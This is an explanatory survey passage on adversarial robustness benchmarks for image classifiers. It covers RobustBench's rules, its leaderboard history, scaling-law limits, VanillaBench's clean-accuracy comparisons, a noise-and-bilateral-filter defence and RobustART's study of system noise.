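Croce and colleagues said that RobustBench would adopt a new standard attack if one had no settings to tune and consistently beat AutoAttack on many models with a similar amount of computation. SDM does not yet meet the first condition, since Liu and colleagues chose its numbers of cycles, stages and steps by experiment and warn that new architectures may need different ones. Adaptive Auto Attack seems closer to meeting these conditions. If RobustBench did switch, old and new scores would not be comparable until someone re-tested the older models.

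## RobustBench: its rules and first findings

AutoAttack gave researchers a common test, but each team still ran it on its own models. In October 2020, a group from Tübingen, Lausanne and Princeton that included both of AutoAttack's designers launched RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose organisers run the test themselves. Croce and colleagues presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. By then RobustBench had more than 120 evaluations and a "model zoo" of over 80 tested models that anyone can download.

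### Tasks

| Dataset | Type of change | Budget | Leaderboard entries in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 63 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10 | Common corruptions | – | 15 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 14 |
| CIFAR-100 | Common corruptions | – | 4 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 6 |
| ImageNet | Common corruptions | – | 7 |

Common corruptions are kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur and fog, that no attacker has optimised. The tester applies 15 kinds at five strengths each and averages the model's accuracy over all 75 combinations. An average makes more sense here than it did in DEEPSEC, because no attacker is choosing the corruption most likely to fool the classifier. However, it gives all 75 combinations equal weight, although some are more common than others in practice.

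ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, too many for a computationally heavy attack, so Croce and colleagues drew 5,000 at random and use them for every model. Models may work at different resolutions, but the attacker can always change each value by at most 4/255. A higher resolution gives the attacker more values to change, so the ImageNet scores are not strictly comparable. Croce and colleagues treat resolution as a design choice, like the architecture.

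### Three restrictions on entries

AutoAttack is fairly easy to defeat with a worthless defence. A rounding step stops the attacks that use gradients, and some randomness often stops Square Attack. RobustBench therefore restricts which models can enter.

**Useful gradients.** RobustBench requires a model's gradients to be generally nonzero, which excludes models that round their inputs. Gradient-free attacks still work on such models, but less well. Athalye and colleagues' substitute gradients also work, but testers have to adapt them to each defence, so they are hard to standardise. Croce and colleagues knew of no competitive defence that relied solely on zero gradients.

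RobustBench requires a model to give the same output every time it receives the same picture. Attackers can often overcome randomness by averaging gradients over many runs, but not always. Randomness also makes robust accuracy harder to define. Suppose a model labels a picture correctly 90% of the time, whatever the attacker changes. An attacker who tries 100 altered versions will almost certainly see at least one mistake, so the model will almost certainly fail a test that counts any mistake. But it has a 90% chance of passing a test that runs it once more on the attacker's final picture.

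RobustBench excludes models that run an optimisation loop each time they label a picture. Some defences, for example, search for the picture closest to the input that an image generator can produce, and label that one instead. To get the gradient, an attacker has to work backwards through the whole search, which is very slow or impossible. Testers usually have to attack such defences with hand-designed losses.

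These rules exclude whole families of defences. Thermometer encoding, random resizing and padding, and region-based classification, which DEEPSEC includes, would be ineligible, as would RealSafe's JPEG and random self-ensemble models. Most of these did badly whenever someone attacked them directly, so the benchmark loses little by leaving them out.

Randomised smoothing is a more serious loss. It labels many noisy copies of a picture and picks the most common label, and for some pictures it can prove that no small change would alter the result. In the current documentation, Croce and colleagues acknowledge that defences with such guarantees can improve robustness even if they break the rules. They also say they do not restrict verifiably robust models, but the ban on randomness has no stated exception.

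The CIFAR-10 leaderboard includes one verifiably robust model that uses no randomness. RobustBench lists its accuracy as 32.64% under AutoAttack and its provable robust accuracy as 32.24%, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most 0.4% of the test images. The model's clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

Croce and colleagues wrote that the rules could discourage research on the excluded methods, and promised to relax them once a reliable standard test for those methods existed. They considered reliable scores more important than openness to every defence. That seems right for a leaderboard, but it means the top entry is only the best of the eligible models.

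### How a model enters the leaderboard

To enter a model, a researcher runs RobustBench's test program and submits the results through a form in the project's code repository. A public paper must describe the method, and the organisers must have the trained weights. Researchers can send the weights privately, but the model then appears only on the leaderboard and not in the model zoo.

The organisers then repeat the test themselves. They can list a model temporarily without its weights if its designers have run AutoAttack, but they mark the result as unverified and may remove it later.

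Each model's record gives both the accuracy its designers published and the accuracy RobustBench measured. For example, a 2020 model by Rice and colleagues has a published robust accuracy of 58% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 53.42%.

Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model. The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known test has produced, and ranks models by the second figure. One current entry keeps 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but RobustBench ranks it at 64.20%, its accuracy when the test also includes adversarial examples made on the network it was built from.

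AutoAttack makes some random choices, but they hardly affect the scores. When Croce and colleagues tested four models with four random seeds each, the standard deviations were at most 0.018 points. The tests took 1.6 to 15.1 hours per model on one graphics processor.

The limited number of test images is a larger source of uncertainty. With 10,000 images and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points. The difference between two similar models is usually less uncertain, because all models are tested on the same images. Still, the 2021 leaderboard ranked a model with 59.66% accuracy above one with 59.64%, a difference of two images.

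### The k-winners-take-all model and the warning flag

Croce and colleagues found that AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness even when the model satisfies all three restrictions. One example is the k-winners-take-all network of Xiao and colleagues, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are largest and make the network's final output jump, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the output nearby.

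Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%. Square Attack, run after the white-box attacks, accounted for more than ten points of the drop, which suggests that the white-box attacks had failed on many images.

Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. Restarts help because the attack searches at random. If one run has a 10% chance of fooling the model on a picture, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 30 independent runs will.

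Even 7.40% may be too high. RobustBench notes that an attack designed for this kind of defence lowered the accuracy of another k-winners-take-all network to 0.16%, although that network had also been trained adversarially.

Because of this case, AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks, or 20 of the 10,000 test images on CIFAR-10. RobustBench flags the entry, and the organisers try further attacks and invite others to do the same. AutoAttack also warns users whose models appear to break one of the three restrictions. These automatic checks date from September 2021, according to a copy of the change log on Ecosyste.ms.

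The flag is useful, but it depends on Square Attack succeeding where the other attacks fail, so a defence that weakens all four attacks may not trigger it. MeanSparse, an addition to adversarially trained networks, has two entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard without a flag. Attacks using substitute gradients lowered the robust accuracy of one from 75.28% to 73.10% and the other from 72.08% to 68.94%. These corrections are much smaller than the one for k-winners-take-all, but large enough to change the ranking. They also show that the rule on gradients can admit models that need an adapted attack.

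About a third of the entries on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, most of them older models, have "Unknown" in the flag column. For these entries, the lack of a warning is not evidence that AutoAttack worked well.

### Improvements on earlier benchmarks

RobustBench avoids most of DEEPSEC's faults. It attacks each defended model directly and reports the worst case for each image. It tests each model against the type of change it was meant to resist, and keeps the changes small enough to preserve the image's true label. It also tests the designers' own trained weights, so a mistake in re-implementing the defence can't distort its score.

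Unlike RealSafe's published table, RobustBench keeps accepting new models. Two contests at NeurIPS in 2017 and 2018 could include only defences that existed by the deadline. RobustML, an earlier website, accepted new defences but relied on volunteers to attack them and ran no standard test of its own. Croce and colleagues report that volunteers attacked the defences too rarely for the site to give a good overview.

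RobustBench did not adopt RealSafe's robustness curves. It tests each task at a single budget, so its scores can't reveal curves that cross.

### What the model zoo showed

The model zoo lets researchers load a tested model with two lines of code. Before it existed, they usually tried new ℓ∞ attacks on the same two defences, PGD training and TRADES. Croce and colleagues warned that attacks could overfit to these models. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model, the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 points, so a small advantage there was weak evidence of a better attack.

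Croce and colleagues also used the model zoo to study robust models. The best ones were still trained with variants of adversarial training. For ℓ∞, the most robust CIFAR-10 model had 92.23% clean accuracy, compared with 94.78% for a model with ordinary training. For ℓ2, the most robust model had 95.74% clean accuracy, higher than the ordinary model. But it also used a much larger network and extra training data, so this does not show that a model can gain ℓ2 robustness without losing clean accuracy.

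#### Corruptions and other changes in the data

Croce and colleagues tested the models on corrupted pictures and on two other datasets with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but different images. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher ordinary accuracy on these datasets and to resist attacks better there.

The results for corruptions depend heavily on the norm. The table compares four networks of the same architecture from Gowal and colleagues to a smaller ordinary network and the best entry on the 2021 corruption leaderboard.

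| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 73.46% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 85.29% | 76.37% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training, extra data | 91.10% | 81.84% |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 90.90% | 84.90% |
| ℓ2 adversarial training, extra data | 94.74% | 87.68% |
| Training designed for corruptions, extra data | 94.93% | 92.17% |

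ℓ2 training did better than ℓ∞ training by about six points with extra data and about nine points without it. Some of the gain over ordinary training may come from the larger networks.

The averages hide large failures. In an example in the documentation, Croce and colleagues tested an ordinary model and three ℓ∞-trained ones on 1,000 pictures with the heaviest fog. The ordinary model labelled 74.4% correctly, compared with 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% for the other three. Heavy fog is only one of the 75 combinations in the average, so it has little influence on the score. The separate results are more useful for choosing a classifier for foggy roads.

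The benefit may not extend to ImageNet either. Croce and colleagues report that one ℓ∞-trained network averages 36.09% accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images, compared with 39.48% for a normally trained one. Both keep just over half of their clean accuracy, so the adversarially trained network seems to score lower mainly because it is less accurate on clean images.

#### Confidence

A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. To measure this, Croce and colleagues sorted each model's predictions into 15 bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

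error = Σ (share of predictions in bin b) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

The ordinary model had a calibration error of about 4%, while the ℓ∞-robust models averaged 21%. Nearly all the robust models were underconfident. The worst-calibrated one had an error of 70% and a clean accuracy of 85.14%. If it was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 15%, close to the 10% of a random guess among ten classes.

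Most of this error is easy to correct. Dividing all the logits by a number below 1, called a temperature, raises the model's confidence without changing the labels it predicts. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first class has a probability of 66.5%. Dividing the logits by 0.5 gives 4, 2 and 0, which raises this probability to 86.7%. Croce and colleagues used the best temperature they found for each model, which greatly reduced the gap between robust and ordinary models but did not close it.

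Most ℓ2-robust models were also underconfident, but one had a lower error than the ordinary model even before any correction, 1.41% compared with 3.71%.

ℓ∞-robust models were also worse than ordinary ones at giving low confidence to images from unfamiliar datasets, while ℓ2-robust models were about as good as ordinary ones.

#### Differences between classes

Robust accuracy varies widely between the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Accuracy on deer dropped unusually far under ℓ∞ attacks, but not under ℓ2 attacks. Croce and colleagues measured the inequality by dividing the standard deviation of the class accuracies by their average. This ratio generally fell as robust accuracy rose, and they conclude that making models more robust reduces the disparities.

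The measure makes this conclusion look stronger than it is. Suppose a model has 30% robust accuracy on one class and 50% on another. The standard deviation is 10 points and the average is 40%, so the ratio is 25%. If both accuracies rise by 20 points, the ratio falls to 17%, although the gap between the classes is unchanged. Comparing models with similar robust accuracy is more informative. The training method MART had noticeably more unequal results across classes than other methods that also reached about 57% robust accuracy.

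For this analysis, Croce and colleagues used Auto-PGD with three target classes and 20 steps for each, which takes much less computation than the full AutoAttack test. The results of the two differed by less than 0.5 points on average.

#### Privacy

A model leaks private information if someone can work out whether a given picture was in its training data. Croce and colleagues guessed whether a picture had been used from the model's confidence in the correct class. They used adversarial versions of the pictures because these revealed more than the originals. Earlier work had found that robust training increased this leakage.

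The results were mixed. Some robust models leaked less than the ordinary one, and leakage had no strong relation to robust accuracy. It depended mostly on overfitting, the gap between accuracy on training pictures and on test pictures. An attacker can exploit this gap by guessing that every correctly labelled picture was in the training data. If half of the pictures were, the share of correct guesses is

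1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

When a model has 90% accuracy on adversarial training pictures and 60% on adversarial test pictures, the attacker is right 65% of the time. Attackers who also used the model's confidence did little better. Training methods that reduce overfitting should therefore reduce leakage, whether or not they improve robustness.

#### Transfer between models

Croce and colleagues used FGSM and ten-step PGD to make adversarial examples on each model, then tested the other models on them. Examples made on robust models transferred well to other robust models but poorly to ordinary ones. This helps explain why RealSafe's undefended CIFAR-10 network did so well in its transfer tests, which used examples made on TRADES, a robust model.

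They also report that adversarial examples transfer strongly from ordinary models to robust ones. That is hard to reconcile with Mądry and colleagues' results, in which a PGD-trained network lost only about one point of accuracy on adversarial examples made using an ordinarily trained copy. A robust model mislabels more clean pictures than an ordinary one, so its low accuracy on transferred examples can look like the effect of the attack.

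### Changes since 2021

The three restrictions still apply, and Croce and colleagues have not added any of the ℓ0, ℓ1 or multi-norm leaderboards they suggested in 2021. The existing leaderboards have grown, and the CIFAR-100 ℓ∞ one had 38 entries in April 2026, up from 14. Every model in the zoo was a variant of the ResNet architecture in 2021, but the zoo now also includes vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, and combinations of several networks.

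In May 2022, Croce and colleagues made the main addition, a second set of corruptions for ImageNet. Its 12 types of corruption use the three-dimensional geometry of the scene, so that fog, for example, can thicken with distance. Testing on them can show whether models have overfitted to the original 15, but RobustBench still ranks models by the older score.

In the same month, they corrected a mistake in the original corruption test for ImageNet. The program had enlarged the corrupted pictures and cropped their edges, although the pictures were already the right size. The correction swapped the ranks of the top two models.

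As of September 2025, Croce and colleagues had last updated the code repository on 31 March of that year.

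## The RobustBench leaderboard from 2020 to 2026

In October 2020, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench kept 65.88% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. In April 2026, the best score was 73.71%, from a model published in 2024. The table lists the leading models and dates each by the paper that introduced it.

| Date | Network | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
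|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real photographs | 91.10% | 65.88% |
| March 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real photographs | 92.23% | 66.58% |
| February 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Later in 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The numbers in a network's name give its depth and width. WideResNet-70-16 has about 70 layers, each 16 times as wide as in the basic version.

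The table leaves out models that scored lower under other attacks than under AutoAttack. If it used AutoAttack scores alone, the 2021 model that lost seven points to a transfer attack would have led until 2024, and MeanSparse would lead today with 75.28% instead of its corrected 73.10%.

### Where the gains came from

Some models on the leaderboard differ in only one respect from another model in the same paper or from an earlier model. Comparing these pairs gives a rough idea of how much each kind of change affects the score. Each model's score is the lowest that any known test has produced.

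| Change | Network | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding real photographs (2020) | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% | 65.87% | 8.7 |
| Larger network, also with added photographs (2020) | WideResNet-28-10 to 70-16 | 62.76% | 65.87% | 3.1 |
| Better data augmentation (2021) | WideResNet-70-16 | 65.87% | 66.56% | 0.7 |
| 20 million newer synthetic images instead of 100 million older ones (2023) | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 67.31% | 3.9 |
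| Modified architecture (2023) | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.4 |
| New training loss (2024) | WideResNet-28-10 | 67.31% | 67.73% | 0.4 |

Data made the largest difference. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, and a network adversarially trained on each of them hundreds of times ends up much more robust on those photographs than on new ones. In 2019 and 2020, researchers added unlabelled photographs from elsewhere and labelled them with an ordinary classifier. Data augmentation creates more training images by altering the existing photographs, for example by pasting part of one into another.

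Since 2023, the leading models have used images from diffusion models instead. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little at a time until a picture appears. It can produce as many new pictures as the trainer wants, so the classifier rarely trains on the same one twice. The row on newer synthetic images shows that quality can matter more than quantity, although the two papers also used different training methods.

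RobustBench does not count synthetic images as extra data, presumably because the generator is itself trained on CIFAR-10. The models it lists as using no extra data therefore include one trained on 300 million synthetic images.

Comparing only WideResNet-34-10 networks trained without additional images of either kind helps isolate the effect of the training method. PGD training, from 2017, scores 44.04%. TRADES reached 53.08% in 2019, and the best later methods reached 56.17% in 2020 and 58.04% in 2022. No newer entry in this group had scored higher by April 2026. Training methods improved a lot up to 2022, but the leaderboard's top score has risen since 2020 mostly because of better data and more computation.

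### Mixing a robust and an accurate network

Another approach combines a robust network with an ordinary one that is more accurate on clean images. Suppose the combination averages their probabilities, with a weight of 0.6 for the robust network and 0.4 for the ordinary one. If an attack makes the ordinary network assign 100% to a wrong class, but the robust network still assigns 90% to the correct class and 5% to that wrong one, the correct class wins by 54% to 43%. On a clean image, the robust network might assign 35% to the correct class and 45% to a wrong one, while the ordinary network assigns them 99% and 1%. The correct class then wins by 61% to 27%.

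This works as long as the robust network is confident when it is right and hesitant when it is wrong. MixedNUTS, a mixture from 2024, rescales the networks' outputs before averaging to widen this difference in confidence. On CIFAR-10 it has 95.19% clean accuracy, about two points more than the best single networks of 2023, and 69.71% robust accuracy, about one point less. The gain in clean accuracy is much larger on CIFAR-100, where Croce and colleagues list MixedNUTS at 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the leading single network. Mixtures have therefore not raised the top robustness score, but they come close to it with less loss of clean accuracy.

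### ImageNet

On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the best score rose from 29.22% in 2019 to 38.14% in 2020, 47.60% in 2022 and 59.56% in February 2023. Croce and colleagues last updated the list in March 2025. Its top model is MIMIR, first described in December 2023, which scores 59.68%, or six more of the 5,000 test images than the February 2023 model.

Larger networks again scored higher. Four ConvNeXt networks from one 2023 paper score 49.46%, 52.42%, 56.14% and 57.70%, from smallest to largest. The smallest is about as large as a ResNet-50 from 2020 that scores 34.96%, so newer designs and training recipes must also account for much of the progress.

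The ImageNet leaderboard is missing at least one much stronger result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record, for a model with about a billion weights trained on about a billion web images. The model does not appear in the March 2025 list, and the highest ImageNet score that *VanillaBench* took from RobustBench for its July 2026 study is 62.12%. That score belongs to another MeanSparse model, and a stronger attack lowers it to 58.92%.

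### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

The current CIFAR-10 leader comes from a study of how much robustness improves with more data and computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They also varied image quality, mostly by changing how many steps the generator took to remove noise. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 for a perfect match. Five steps gave an FID of 35.54, and twenty steps gave 1.82.

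For images of a given quality, they fitted the formula

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where L is a test loss that covers both clean and attacked images, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. Better images lower both B and E.

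Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, compared with 6 × N × D for a typical language model. A ten-step attack on every training image makes each update take about nine times as much computation, and image networks also reuse each weight at many positions in the image. Bartoldson and colleagues found that, with good synthetic images, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, so someone with four times the computing power should roughly double both.

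By this standard, the leader from February 2023, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it used. With the same amount of training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights on more images and reached 71.59%, a gain of 0.9 points. More computation and a larger network added another 2.1 points, bringing the result to 73.71%. They also trained a network on synthetic images alone, which reached 71.7%.

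The formula also predicts that, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images, the loss would fall only to a level that corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that accuracy would require about 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best network needed. This would take 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 chips.

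The slow returns within the tested range are well supported. The ceiling is much less certain, because it requires extrapolating over more than eight orders of magnitude, and the formula assumes a constant E from the start. All the networks were WideResNets trained similarly, so a better training method could change the curve.

#### The human comparison

Bartoldson and colleagues then checked whether people can exceed 90% accuracy. Their best network mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 each labelled these 2,629 altered images. If the other 7,371 images are counted as labelled correctly, the people's average accuracy on the whole set is 90.46% and GPT-4's is 85.31%.

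The three people correctly labelled about 64% of the images that had fooled the network. Their accuracy was 25% lower than on the unmodified versions, so they also mislabelled more than a tenth of those. Some of the errors therefore come from photographs that are hard to recognise at 32 by 32 pixels even without an attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues classified 727 of the altered images as invalid, meaning they no longer clearly show the labelled object. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most participants gave the same wrong label as the network.

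This is a problem for the benchmark, because a budget of 8/255 is supposed to preserve the true label. If the 727 images are invalid, a classifier that always agreed with people would score at most about 93% on this set. The problem may grow as models improve. Earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones.

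They propose removing invalid images from the test, which would raise their network's score to 79.49%. But they looked for invalid images only among those their network got wrong, so removing them could only raise its score. AutoAttack also changes images differently for each model, so an image that became invalid in this test may stay recognisable when the attack targets another network. A fair version would need people to recheck the images for every model. The human figure also comes from three participants from the research team, too few to put much weight on how closely it matches the predicted ceiling.

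### VanillaBench and the cost in clean accuracy

RobustBench gives each model's clean accuracy but not what an ordinary model would have achieved. VanillaBench adds this comparison for 186 models from four RobustBench leaderboards. It subtracts the ordinary model's accuracy from the robust model's clean accuracy, so a negative number means the robust model is less accurate on clean images.

VanillaBench compares each robust model with several ordinary ones, including the best and median models on public accuracy leaderboards, the best model available when the robust model appeared, and a model with the same architecture. Where nobody had published an accuracy for the same architecture, VanillaBench used a similar architecture. The table gives the average differences in percentage points.

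| Leaderboard | Models | Average robust accuracy | Against the best ordinary model | Against the same or a similar architecture | Against exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 53.44% | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 76.36% | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 32.12% | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 46.69% | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

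Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary model overstates how much robust training reduces accuracy, because the ordinary model usually has a newer architecture and may have trained on far more data. The comparison is still the relevant one for someone choosing between the two. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the best ordinary model has 99.50% accuracy and the most robust model has 93.68%, so the robust model makes more than twelve times as many mistakes.

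The comparisons by architecture are fairer but can understate the accuracy lost to robustness. VanillaBench compares robust versions of WideResNet-70-16 with an ordinary WideResNet-40-8, a much smaller network with 95.34% accuracy. The best robust versions were also trained on 50 million synthetic images. An ordinary WideResNet-70-16 trained on the same images might well be more accurate than 95.34%.

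The averages include every entry, even failed defences whose accuracy AutoAttack reduced to almost 0%. They also include the small verifiably robust network, whose clean accuracy of 44.73% is 54.8 points below that of the best ordinary model. The ten most robust models on each leaderboard give a better picture of how much robustness reduces clean accuracy today. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, these models average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. On CIFAR-100, the gap is still 21.2 points.

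The gap has narrowed, though not steadily. The average robust CIFAR-10 model trailed the best ordinary model of its time by 12.4 points in 2019, 14.9 in 2020, 6.3 in 2023 and 8.1 in 2024. On ImageNet the gap fell from 25.0 points in 2019 to 13.7 in 2024. Ordinary CIFAR-10 models had almost no room to improve after 2019, so nearly all of the change on that dataset comes from the robust models.

VanillaBench ranks models by AutoAttack accuracy alone, so it still lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model. This ranking doesn't affect the differences in clean accuracy.

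### Noise and filtering in front of the network

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, June 2026) reported a way to reach the top of the leaderboard with less computation. The method adds random noise to each picture, smooths the picture with a series of filters and passes the result to an adversarially trained network, both during training and when the network labels pictures.

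A bilateral filter replaces each pixel p with a weighted average of its neighbours q:

new value of p = (1/W) Σ I(q) · G₁(distance between p and q) · G₂(|I(p) − I(q)|)

I is the original value, G₁ and G₂ are bell curves, and W makes the weights add up to 1. G₂ gives very little weight to a neighbour with a very different colour. A pixel of value 100 next to values of 102 and 200 therefore moves towards 102 and is barely affected by 200, so the filter removes small irregularities but keeps edges.

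Stalder and colleagues argue that noise and filters stop different attacks. Random noise usually moves an image out of a thin region of adversarial examples, but not out of a large one. A filter pulls the image back towards the original, which helps unless the region reaches very close to the original. In a test on small CIFAR-10 networks without adversarial training, filtering raised accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack from 0.2% to 1.0%, noise raised it to 25.5%, and the two together raised it to 36.5%. When the attacker averaged gradients over the random noise, accuracy with the combined defence fell to 18.9%.

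The table shows the results with adversarial training.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Standard AutoAttack | AutoAttack with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |
| WideResNet-82-12 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.04% | 71.41% | – |
| WideResNet-82-12 with noise and filters | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

Stalder and colleagues write that their model ranks second under AutoAttack and third overall, which matches the scores. Its 74.32% under AutoAttack is behind only MeanSparse's uncorrected 75.28%, and its overall 73.00% is behind the leader's 73.71% and MeanSparse's corrected 73.10%. However, the model is ineligible for RobustBench, which bans randomness, because it adds fresh noise each time it classifies an image. The fairer score is 73.00%, because the attack used to measure it averages over the noise. The result is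 still impressive given that the model needed only about 35% of the leader's training computation.

Stalder and colleagues ran an adaptive attack called TABPDA, which leaves out the noise, makes adversarial examples on filtered images and uses substitute gradients for the filter. On two smaller networks, WideResNet-28-4 and WideResNet-28-10, noise and filtering still raised accuracy by at least 5.5% at the usual perturbation budget under every attack they tried. But the defence's extra advantage at larger budgets mostly disappeared under TABPDA, and they suspect that the filter masks gradients.

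They do not report this attack for the WideResNet-82-12 that scored 73.00%. AutoAttack's usual version for randomized models is not an adequate substitute, because it leaves out the gradient-free Square Attack. A convincing test would attack the largest network with substitute gradients for the filter, averaged over many draws of the noise. Until someone runs this test, 73.00% is an upper bound on robust accuracy that could easily fall.

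The preprocessor's measured benefit also depends on which plain network it is compared with. Stalder and colleagues trained a plain WideResNet-28-10 on 20 million synthetic images and got 64.40%, while RobustBench lists 67.31% for the same architecture and number of images. They mention a gap of this kind but could not explain it. Noise and filtering raised their network to 70.9% with averaged gradients, which is 6.5 points above their plain version and 3.6 points above the one on the leaderboard.

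The gains also shrank as the networks grew. Stalder and colleagues suggest that the models may be approaching the 90% ceiling, or that large networks learn to do something similar to the preprocessing on their own. The second explanation seems more likely, since the models are still far from 90%, at 74%.

### How large a difference has to be

RobustBench tests all models on the same images, so the uncertainty in the gap between two models' scores depends on how often only one of them is right. If this happens on 800 of the 10,000 images, the standard error of the gap is about √800 / 10,000, or 0.28 percentage points, and the gap has to exceed about 0.55 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. At the same rate on ImageNet's 5,000 images, it has to exceed about 0.8 points.

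By this measure, chance could explain the 0.4-point gains from the modified architecture in 2023 and the new loss in 2024, but not the 2.1-point gap between Bartoldson and colleagues' two best networks.

That calculation only covers whether one trained network is more robust than another. To show that one training method is better, researchers also have to allow for differences between training runs. If the results of repeated runs have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × s. In Stalder and colleagues' small networks, s was between 0.4 and 1.5 points under the ℓ∞ attack. Large adversarially trained networks may vary less, but they take so much compute to train that Stalder and colleagues could not measure their variation. With s = 0.5, a gap between single runs would have to exceed about 1.4 points to show that one method is better.

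Data and network size can have even larger effects. Extra photographs added 8.7 points, and a larger network added 3.1. A lead of under half a point on CIFAR-10 is best read as a tie. A lead of one or two points probably means the higher-ranked network is more robust to AutoAttack, but it is evidence for a better method only if the two networks had similar architectures, data and training computation.

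## RobustART (2021): the effect of architecture and training

RobustBench's scores mix the effects of architecture, data and training. Tang and colleagues designed *RobustART* (2021) to separate some of these effects. They trained many networks on ImageNet in nearly the same way to see how robustness depends on architecture, and measured the effect of individual training techniques. The benchmark gives good evidence that architecture affects robustness, but its ranking of architecture families has held up much less well.

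### Networks and training techniques

The benchmark covers 49 known architectures, mostly from three families. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), such as ResNet, slide small filters across the picture. Transformers, such as ViT and DeiT, use a mechanism called attention to calculate how much each patch of the picture should use information from the others. MLP-Mixers also work on patches but combine them with weights that stay the same for every picture.

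Another 1,200 networks come from architecture search. A program trains one large network and samples smaller ones from it that differ in properties such as depth and width. This gives researchers many closely related networks that they don't have to train from scratch.

Tang and colleagues also tested 11 training techniques, including adversarial training, data augmentation, pre-training on a larger dataset and the AdamW optimizer.

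To compare architectures, they used "aligned" training, giving the networks the same training settings as far as possible. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) explain why this matters in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* Earlier studies had found transformers more robust than CNNs, but they typically compared a transformer with about 86 million weights to a ResNet-50 with about 25 million. The two networks also differed in training data, augmentation and number of epochs, and any of these differences could have caused the result.

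### System noise

RobustART tests networks against three kinds of noise. Adversarial noise comes from attacks, and natural noise includes the common corruptions that RobustBench also uses. System noise comes from differences between the software used to prepare images during training and when the model is in use.

A JPEG file stores a picture as a sum of wave patterns, which a decoder turns back into pixels. Some decoders use faster, less exact arithmetic, so two programs can get slightly different pixel values from the same file. Networks also usually need pictures of a fixed size, and resizing requires a rule for estimating values between existing pixels. For a point a quarter of the way from a pixel of value 100 to one of value 200, the nearest-neighbour rule gives 100 and linear interpolation gives 125.

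In *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) built a test set called ImageNet-S from three decoders and six resizing methods. In an extreme example, they shrank an artificial 6-by-6-pixel picture to 3 by 3 with the nearest-neighbour rule. The program Pillow returned an all-black picture, and OpenCV an all-white one.

The effect on real photographs is smaller. A ResNet-50 scored between 76.7% and 78.0% with the six resizing methods, and its accuracy varied by only 0.03 points across the three decoders. A fourth decoder, DALI, gave 78.1%. Wang and colleagues report an average of 66.4% for the six resizing methods, which is lower than all six results, apparently because they divided the sum by seven. Their standard deviations are correct.

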